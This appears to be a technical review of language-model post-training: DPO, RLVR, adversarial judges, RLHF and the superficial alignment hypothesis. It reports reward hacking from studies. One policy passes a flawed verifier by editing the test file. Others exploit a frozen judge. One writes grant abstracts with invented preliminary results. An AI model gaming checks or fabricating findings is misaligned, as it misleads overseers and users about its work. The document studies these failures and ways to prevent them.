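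$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In DPO, the policy serves as its own reward model. An answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training has changed its probability. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. Under ideal conditions DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but it reaches that optimum by classifying a fixed set of comparisons. DPO doesn't search for answers that score well, so in this respect it is closer to SFT than to adversarial training.

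RLVR keeps the search but replaces the learned judge with a verifier. If the verifier gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, and the objective keeps a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the formula again multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 22,000. A policy that solved a problem in 5% of its attempts would then solve it in 99.9%. The correct answers keep their relative proportions because the verifier scores them all the same. *Right in the Right Way* makes the related point that the RLVR objective defines success precisely but doesn't specify how the policy should achieve it.

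The table orders the methods roughly from the least to the most adversarial.

| Method | Trains on the policy's new answers | Judge | When the judge changes | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | no | none | – | copy of the example answers |
| DPO | no | the policy itself | as the policy trains | reference model, reweighted by preference |
| RLVR with a KL penalty | yes | program | never | reference model, reweighted by correctness |
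| RLHF | yes | reward model | never | reference model, reweighted by predicted preference |
| Iterated RLHF | yes | reward model | between rounds | the same, with a newer reward model |
| Training against a discriminator | yes | discriminator | throughout | copy of the reference answers |

The methods at the two ends of the table have the same ideal result. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a simple version of SPIN, a self-play method, even has the same average update as SFT. SPIN looks adversarial because it treats a demonstration as the preferred answer and the policy's own sample as the rejected one. But pushing down all of the model's own samples with equal weight has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still sum to one, so only the push towards the demonstrations remains.

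### When a separate reward model helps

If DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, it is odd that developers train a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling new answers from the policy doesn't add any. They describe RLHF as a detour that first fits a reward model to the comparisons, which minimises a forward KL, and then fits a policy to the reward model, which minimises a reverse KL. They prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences, and optimisation is perfect, RLHF produces the same policy as fitting the comparisons directly.

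Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts by two methods, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimiser for both. The direct method was ordinary DPO. In the second method, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the second method won by a clear margin. In a test with different amounts of data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points of win rate. A round of the second method also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

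Both routes took the same number of training steps, so extra training can't explain the difference. Nearly tripling the data by adding prompts hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that the extra samples make optimisation easier. The improvement on top of DPO also remained when all the comparisons came from a single model, so it didn't depend on training the reward model on a wide range of answers.

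Swamy and colleagues propose that a separate reward model helps when judging an answer is simpler than writing one. Learning a simple rule for telling good summaries from bad ones takes fewer comparisons than learning to write good ones. Once the reward model has learned such a rule, reinforcement learning only searches policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies. With unlimited comparisons the advantage should vanish, because the data would completely determine the policy.

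Some of their evidence is direct. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. They also tested two cases in which judging shouldn't be easier. With two-word summaries, which need little planning, the reward model added at most about one point of win rate. It added nothing when they scored summaries by word overlap with a human-written reference, where a good judge would have to know the reference and could simply write it out.

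*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes part of this account. Earlier work, including that of Swamy and colleagues, had found that the implicit reward in a DPO-trained model ranks answers less accurately than a separate reward model does. Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which counts against the explanation that it ranks less accurately because it has to learn both. To score correct answers above incorrect ones by some margin, it only needs to make the correct ones more likely by a factor of at most exp(margin/β). For a margin of 1 and a β of 0.1, that is the factor of 22,000 from the worked example, which raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer to only about 0.002%.

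They confirmed this on a puzzle where the goal is to find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the implicit model generated no valid routes.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too heavily on exact wording. In one test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. When the subject changed and not just the wording, with training on general chat and testing on mathematics and code, the implicit model did as well as the separate one or better.

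The objection weakens the theory more than the experiments. Razin and colleagues measured how well models rank answers, while the main result of Swamy and colleagues is about how well the trained policies write. Sensitivity to wording also doesn't obviously explain why the reward model's advantage vanished in exactly the two cases where Swamy and colleagues predicted it would. But those two cases were tested on only one task, with small models. A separate reward model probably helps most when comparisons are scarce and good answers are much easier to recognise than to produce, but the reason is still an open question.

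## What can a judge trained alongside the model teach that imitation cannot?

A judge trained alongside the model can teach it to work towards an answer when the training data contain only the finished answer. SFT on the same data trains the model to write the answer straight away. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, training with a judge made a large difference on tasks that take many steps, such as long multiplication, though imitation did better on one task. Most of the systems in these experiments are adversarial in the strict sense, because the judge keeps training against the model.

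### The training loop

Bou and colleagues call their version Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). It needs a set of prompts with reference answers, a policy and a judge, and both models start out as pretrained language models. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy takes a batch of prompts (128 in the multiplication experiment) and writes eight attempts at each one. An attempt consists of written-out reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format.
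2. The attempt's reward is the judge's probability that the final answer is a reference.
3. GRPO updates the policy on the whole attempt, including the reasoning, with a KL penalty.
4. The judge trains on the policy's new answers and the matching references.

The references never include any reasoning. Useful reasoning becomes more common only because it tends to lead to answers that score well.

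RAL uses an update gate to stop the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy. The gate skips the judge's update when a running average of the judge's accuracy is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After a set number of skipped updates in a row (20 or 50), the judge trains anyway.

For their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, the researchers added two more stabilisers. A replay buffer mixes answers from the last 500 batches into the judge's training data, so that the policy can't return to an old trick that the judge no longer detects. The rewards come from a judge whose weights are a moving average of those of the judge in training. This average moves only 0.5% of the way towards the latest weights at each update, so the rewards change gradually.

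### Learning from bare answers

Bou and colleagues first tried RAL on three tasks where a program could check the answers, and used the program only to measure the results. In the first task, the model multiplies two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, it edits a small Python file to combine three or four given numbers into a target value. In the third, it works out a molecule's formula from SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule as a line of text. The table gives the average reward for Countdown-Code and the share of held-out problems solved for the other two tasks.

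| Task (size of policy) | SFT | Verifier | Judge × verifier | RAL, judge of equal size | RAL, largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (0.6B) | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code (1.7B) | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| SMILES to formula (8B) | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) |

I would call RAL and the verifier tied on the first two tasks. The differences are within the margins of error, and RAL trained for longer than the verifier runs did.

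For multiplication, the theory also predicts a tie. Every reference is the one correct product, so the ideal discriminator gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct one 1/(1 + p), where p is the share of the policy's answers that are correct. The score for a correct answer falls from 0.95 when p is 5% to 0.5 when the policy is always right. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so their absolute level doesn't matter, and a perfect judge would train the policy exactly as a verifier does.

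The judges' prompts also included the criteria for a correct answer. In multiplication the prompt describes the reference as the exact product, and in Countdown-Code it lists the rules for a valid solution. The judge didn't have to infer these criteria from examples, but it had to apply them in a single token, without any working of its own.

SFT's score of 0.005 on multiplication also needs careful interpretation. The SFT model was tested with its reasoning mode switched off, so it had to write the product immediately, as it had in training. The first digit of an eight-digit product can depend on carries from all the digits to its right, which is a lot for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to compute before writing anything. The RAL policy could use up to 2,048 tokens, most of them for working. The two models therefore differ in both their training objective and the amount of computation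 behind each answer. These differences are hard to separate in practice, since SFT on bare answers trains a model to skip the working.

### Why imitation won on the chemistry task

In SMILES, ethanol is written as CCO, which leaves out the hydrogen atoms included in its formula, C2H6O. SFT solved 94.5% of these conversion problems without written reasoning, compared with 81.6% for RAL.

Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less on this task, which seems right. The task is mostly adding up the atoms that each symbol contributes, and a network can do much of that in parallel while it reads the string. The policy was also far larger than the one in the multiplication experiment. When a task doesn't need written working, SFT benefits from its denser signal, because its loss corrects the count of each element separately, whereas the judge gives one score for the whole formula.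 The judge's quality is probably not the problem, because training against the exact verifier did even worse.

RAL's wide margin over the verifier, 0.816 to 0.679, is more surprising. The researchers attribute it to the partial credit that a learned judge gives. If four attempts at a problem are all wrong, a verifier gives them all zero, and GRPO has no signal to train on. If a judge scores them 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, GRPO makes the first more likely and the last two less likely. The judge's scores did track how close a wrong formula was to the right one, and groups with no correct answer were probably common, since the policy started at a lower accuracy on this task than on the others.

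One of the paper's baselines, which multiplies the judge's score by the verifier's, doesn't fit this explanation. It also gives zero to every wrong answer. Correct answers to the same problem are nearly always the same string, so they get the same score, and GRPO's rescaling removes any effect of the score's size. This baseline should therefore have trained almost exactly like the verifier run, yet it reached 0.776. The published margins of error are about what 800 test questions would produce by themselves, so they don't include differences between training runs, and some of RAL's lead over the verifier may be luck.

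### How good the judge has to be

Larger judges gave better results on all three tasks. On Countdown-Code, runs with small judges levelled off or got worse, while the 14-billion-parameter judge brought the policy close to the verifier's result. The 32-billion-parameter judge, about 19 times the size of the policy, did slightly better after 4,000 steps.

Cai and colleagues train one model as both critic and policy, so the two do not differ in size. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them in writing, and then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. A tie gives each side part of the reward. They chose comparisons because a critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess once the policy matches the expert, and its random verdicts make the reward noisy.

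This method, called RARO, came close to training with a verifier (RLVR) on one task but not on another. On a version of Countdown where the target is always 24, RARO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 2.0% to 54.4%, compared with 40.7% for SFT and 57.7% for RLVR. On DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5% with RARO, 8.7 points below RLVR, and smaller models fell short of RLVR by 9.6 and 6.7 points. SFT brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 42.3%, slightly below its score before fine-tuning.

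Checking a Countdown solution takes a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem, and a critic with the same weights as the policy has no advantage over the policy there. This is consistent with Bou and colleagues' finding that larger judges help, although neither group tested a much larger critic on DeepMath.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether imitation does better when the examples include reasoning. They had the starting model write a rationale for each expert answer, then trained it on both the rationales and the answers. On Countdown, this method scored only 12.5%, far below SFT on answers alone. On DeepMath, it helped the 7-billion-parameter model, which reached 48.6%, still about nine points below RARO.

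Rationales from a weak model may just be poor examples. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave both methods reasoning written by experts or by stronger models. Their learned reward beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.8% with the learned reward and 70.1% with SFT. However, the count of seven uses the best of three versions of the reward in each case, which favours the method. The versions differed a lot, and with a reward for every token, the same model scored only 38.4% on the same problems.

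Their method is also only partly adversarial. It counts a policy's reasoning as a good example if the final answer agrees with the expert's. On problems with a single correct answer, a verifier makes the same check. The result shows that reinforcement learning can get more than SFT from demonstrations that include reasoning, but the answer check may account for much of the gain.

### Open-ended writing

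Most writing tasks have no correct answer to check against, so a learned judge is more useful there. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one for distillation, the training of a smaller model (the student) on a stronger model's outputs. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains the judge, called a discriminator, to score GPT-5-Chat's replies above the student's replies to the same prompts. The student is trained to raise the scores of its own replies.

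GPT-4o rated the results on a scale where 50 means parity with its own answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after SFT on the teacher's replies and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. The differences are small, but GAD beat SFT for all five students on all four test sets, and human raters usually preferred its replies. On prompts from other sources, SFT often failed to raise scores or even lowered them. The SFT student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower, so it seems to have learned more of the teacher's wording than of what made the replies good.

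The discriminator may not need to keep training for the student to get this benefit. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled the student's replies once, before any training. After a short round of SFT, it applied DPO with the teacher's reply as the preferred answer and the student's old reply as the rejected one. This matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 settings and took about 4 hours, compared with GAD's 40. Refreshing the student's replies partway through training made the results worse. Chen and colleagues argue that the method works because a small student's replies are almost always worse than the teacher's, and they expect this to stop holding as students approach their teachers in quality.

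A fixed set of comparisons did not work as well for reasoning. Cai and colleagues tried three rounds of DPO with expert answers preferred over the policy's own, and it did no better than SFT on either Countdown or DeepMath. This is probably because the expert answers left out the reasoning steps, so neither method could reinforce them. Chat replies, by contrast, contain everything the student needs to copy.

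Judge size also mattered less for chat. Chi and colleagues found that a discriminator larger than the student lowered the scores slightly. This may be because a larger discriminator can separate the two models' styles too easily, and GAD has no gate to limit its updates.

#### What happens when the judge is frozen

When the discriminator was frozen, the student in GAD began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that were far from the teacher's style. The researchers saw no such behaviour over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept training.

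Bou and colleagues saw a more dramatic failure when they trained a model to write research abstracts. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the model's prompt didn't mention a field. In one run, the judge was a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to pick the real abstract from a pair of one real and one generated, and was told in its prompt that the real abstracts were biomedical. The model's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which the researchers didn't count as a biomedical topic. With a judge that kept training, nearly all of the abstracts became biomedical, and their diversity dipped and then recovered.

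A judge in training can detect repetition that a frozen judge misses when it sees one generated abstract at a time. Each oyster abstract looks plausible by itself, but the judge in training soon learns that oysters are a reliable sign of a generated abstract. If one reference in 1,000 were about oysters and microplastics, an ideal discriminator would give such an abstract a score of about 0.001 once abstracts like it made up 98% of the policy's output. The two runs also used different judge models and scoring methods, so the comparison in GAD is better evidence for the effect of freezing alone.

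#### The grant-abstract test

Bou and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter policy against a 235-billion-parameter judge to write grant abstracts from their titles. To test it, they showed evaluators a real abstract and a generated one with the same title and asked which was generated. The human evaluators all held or were studying for a PhD in a biomedical field. The table shows how often evaluators picked the wrong one; guessing would give 50%.

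| Writer of the abstract | Human experts fooled | Five language models fooled (average) |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same model before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |
| SFT on the same abstracts | not tested | 4% |

The experts could not tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. The effect of the training is less certain, because RAL fooled them 55% of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points, and the starting model already fooled them 44% of the time. The results with language models as judges are clearer evidence of an effect, because RAL was the only method that often fooled them.

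An abstract can be convincing without being good science. The policy saw only a title, so it had to make up any preliminary findings. One abstract that fooled most of the experts reports success in mice with a treatment that does not exist. The judge rewarded claims of preliminary findings because real grant abstracts contain them. Cai and colleagues had similar success with poems. GPT-5 preferred RARO's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT, but the rewards fluctuated during training.

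### Combining the judge with a verifier

A verifier can check whether code works but not whether it looks like something a programmer would write. The method in *Right in the Right Way*, called VARL, rewards both by multiplying the two scores:

$$r(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes}] \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

The first factor is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, which might be the whole answer or only a summary of it.

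The researchers first tested VARL on fixing bugs in short Python programs, using human-written fixes as demonstrations. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as RLVR did. But the model trained with RLVR learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction in the prompt not to, while the model trained with VARL made small edits like those in the human fixes. SFT also led to small edits, but they often didn't work. Training against the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

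That last result seems to conflict with RAL, where the discriminator alone was enough. The tasks differ, but *Right in the Right Way* also reports little gain from the discriminator alone on Countdown-Code, the task on which RAL matched a verifier. The discriminator in *Right in the Right Way* was the same size as the policy, and one pass through the data took only about 120 training steps. RAL needed a much larger discriminator and thousands of steps.

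For stories, a frozen language model replaced the verifier and compared each story with one written by a person. VARL raised the share of comparisons its stories won from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different, stronger model. RLVR's stories won slightly more often, but about 30% were overwritten and over half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. VARL's stories stayed varied and much closer to the mix found in the human stories.

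The discriminator in this experiment received only descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When it received the full text, it relied on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) also trains its discriminator on developer-chosen features, but uses no verifier.

The researchers' third test, Countdown-Code, used a flawed verifier that the model could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the puzzle, and 10% of the demonstrations did this. After SFT followed by RLVR, over 96% of the policy's answers cheated, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it at either strength tried. With VARL, 1% cheated, and the share of puzzles actually solved rose from 20% to 60%.

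Cheating began to spread early in VARL's training, around step 30, but soon fell again. The formula for the ideal discriminator explains why. If 96% of the policy's passing answers cheated and 10% of the demonstrations did, the discriminator would give a cheating answer 0.09 and an honest one 0.96. It matters that this score is multiplied by the score for passing, because adding them would still give the cheating answer more than 1 point. But the same formula implies that the pressure against cheating should disappear once the rate falls to the demonstrations' 10%, so it doesn't explain the further fall to 1%. Perhaps a policy that rarely cheats produces too few cheating answers for training to reinforce.

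### What the models already knew

These experiments show that the training objective can change how much a model learns from the same data. But every policy started as a capable language model, so the experiments don't show that judged training can create a skill without pretraining. RAL's policies were Qwen3 models that could already write out their reasoning. The policies in VARL, RARO and GAD had all been instruction-tuned, and Cai and colleagues say they chose such models so that training could focus on reasoning rather than understanding language.

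The lowest reported starting accuracy among the reasoning tasks is RARO's 2.0% on Countdown, and even that doesn't mean the model lacked the skill. A model with a 2% chance of solving each puzzle on each attempt would solve about 87% of them at least once in 100 attempts. Whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve in many attempts is a separate dispute.

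Caccia and colleagues' earlier work is the closest thing to an experiment without pretraining. Their adversarial text generators did worse than generators trained with plain next-token prediction. Much else has changed since then, including model size, so this is only weak evidence that adversarial training now works because of pretraining. Chi and colleagues' work on GAD gives similar evidence on a smaller scale. Even an instruction-tuned student did better if it first did one pass of ordinary SFT through the data. If it skipped this step, then early in training the discriminator could easily tell its replies from the teacher's.

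A 32-billion-parameter judge can also score a smaller policy's answers using what it learned in pretraining, which includes a good deal of arithmetic and chemistry. The reference answers are RAL's only examples of the task, but some of what the policy learns from the scores may come from the judge's pretraining text.

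## What did instruction tuning and RLHF change in working assistants?

Instruction tuning and RLHF changed how assistants respond far more than what they know. In published comparisons, people strongly preferred the tuned models, while average exam scores barely changed. Those averages can hide losses on individual exams. Researchers also disagree about whether the change is superficial, partly because its size looks different when measured by tokens, weights or test scores.

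### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-documented early case. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe training it from GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers used about 13,000 prompts with such answers for SFT. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the SFT model against this reward model on 31,000 customer prompts, with a KL penalty. Modern systems often use millions of SFT examples, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

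The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions, so a good prompt could achieve part of the training's effect.

The smaller model could be preferred without knowing more, because more than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and GPT-3 often didn't attempt the task. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced a list of other story assignments. InstructGPT wrote the story, although over 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. On a question about a piece of code, GPT-3 gave the right answer in about half of its attempts. The researchers picked these prompts by hand, but the results illustrate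 how training can change what a model does by default with abilities it already has.

InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. The advantage disappeared without that request, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It also made the model less likely to make up information on tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the supplied text. InstructGPT did so 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

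Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, they added pretraining updates to the usual penalised RLHF objective, $J(\pi)$:

$$J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}[\ln \pi(x)]$$

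The last term is the next-token objective on pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding this term reduced the performance losses on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, and it had little effect on the contractors' preferences. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as the pretraining term. It reduced the reward considerably, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This may be because the penalty is an average over the policy's answers to customers' prompts, so it restrains the policy only on similar prompts. The pretraining term acts on a much wider range of text.

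### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that the model's exam abilities come mainly from pretraining.

Scores on individual exams changed more than the average. Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is noise, since the microeconomics section had only 30 questions and the drop is four answers. But the average could also be stable because real gains offset real losses.

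The test measured what the base model could do when the prompts included solved problems with explanations, so the model didn't have to work out that it should answer the question. OpenAI did not use the free-response questions to compare the models, because its way of sampling those answers probably favours a model that follows instructions.

RLHF made a larger difference on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. The GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was much better after RLHF. RLHF may have done this without teaching the model new facts, by making correct answers it had already learned more likely than misconceptions.

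RLHF also worsened the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives an option a probability of 70%, that option is right about 70% of the time. The GPT-4 base model was close to well calibrated on a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but the post-trained model was much less so.

The two training objectives may explain this. Next-token training rewards probabilities that match frequencies. Suppose that on some group of questions the base model gives one option 60% and another 40%, and that each is right that often. A judge that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one will score the first option 0.2 higher on average. If the model can't tell the questions apart and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the first option's odds by $e^2$, or 7.4. It then chooses that option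 92% of the time, although the option is still right only 60% of the time. GPT-4's reward was more complicated, but any judge that favours the more likely answer would push in this direction. The same sharpening can make a model's writing less varied.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

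"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. The model also outperformed one of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

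These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in 57% of cases. A thousand examples were not enough to make the model refuse harmful requests reliably. Only 13 of the examples involved such requests, and the model responded safely to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared models token by token to get more direct evidence. A tuned model wrote an answer, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same text so far and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. For Llama-2 7B and its chat version, that token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the differences were in words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and they were largest near the start of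 an answer. Words that carried factual content usually matched.

They also tried replacing fine-tuning with a fixed prompt that contained instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. In their evaluation, base models with this prompt matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B.

#### Objections

Human preferences are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because people can mistake a good style for a good answer. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models tuned on the outputs of stronger commercial ones. These models improved in style, persona and instruction following, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, and crowd workers had trouble noticing the shortfall. This weakens the evidence from *LIMA* more than it weakens the hypothesis, because if copying a stronger assistant adds so little ability,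 the ability probably depends on the base model.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenge that hypothesis. They tuned Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples or on 1,000 examples of a single task, either grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) or multi-step questions (SubQA). They measured accuracy and used GPT-4o to choose between the models' answers.

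| Test | Measure | LIMA examples | Task examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | accuracy | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K | comparisons won | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | accuracy | 21% | 36% |
| SubQA | comparisons won | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the model that was wrong more often.

In further runs with different amounts of task data, formatting improved mostly over the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more were added. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, across the models and tasks tested. A model tuned on multi-step questions also became better than its base model at learning and using facts about recent events.

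This is good evidence that fine-tuning on more than a thousand examples can bring further gains, and that those gains go beyond style. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds new capabilities, because we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model learned a new skill or got better at using one it already had.

#### A more precise version

Successful tuning with few examples or a prompt does not settle how much of alignment is superficial, as *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out. It shows only that superficial methods work to some extent. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task $T$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches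 a score of $\delta$ with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so the measure puts different kinds of evidence on one scale. The hypothesis is then that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many difficult tasks.

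No one can compute the true minimum size, but every working program gives an upper limit on it. In tests of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 models on mathematics, translation and instruction following, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 90,000 times as much.

In their comparison of checkpoints, pretraining first made strong performance possible, but reaching the pretrained models' best performance typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same performance. This fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a little data fixed the format, while accuracy kept improving with more data.

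A short program can be hard to find, just as a short password can be hard to guess. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the search that produced it. The Olmo 3 base models have also been through midtraining, so short programs for them don't show that ordinary web text supplied everything else.

The hypothesis is therefore best supported as a claim that pretraining supplies most of the information these tasks need. But post-training does more than adjust style, and its benefits keep growing past a thousand examples. It is harder to tell whether the large gains from RLVR on reasoning go beyond what the base model could already do.

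### How far the weights move

Another way to measure the effect of post-training is to count the parameters it changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, changed roughly 5–30% of the parameters, while SFT changed 85–94%.

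Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of the changed parameters. The researchers then repeated two training runs, updating only the parameters that had changed the first time. Each repeat produced almost the same model as the original run, with no parameter differing by more than 0.0001.

Reinforcement learning changes few parameters, possibly because it trains on text close to what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best answers also changed relatively few parameters, which supports this explanation.

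Much of this sparsity may come from rounding, however. Models usually store their weights in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, which can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003, so it would take around 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that the underlying gradients affect nearly all parameters, and cites a result that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

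*The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that rounding makes the updates look sparser, but argues that reinforcement learning also tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to each matrix's main directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed parameters grows as reinforcement learning continues. The number of changed parameters therefore depends on the number format, the step size and the length of training, so it is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

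Instruction tuning can also change the same layer by different amounts in different models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) compared the output layers of two small models before and after instruction tuning. Gemma-2-2B's layer was almost unchanged, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's changed substantially. Even so, Qwen's layer still contained groups of words that Miyashita considered unfit to print.

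#### Training 13 parameters

Another approach is to limit how many numbers training can adjust. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes at two bytes each. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. One likely reason is that SFT also has to fit the wording of the examples, whereas reinforcement learning only has to favour answers that score well.

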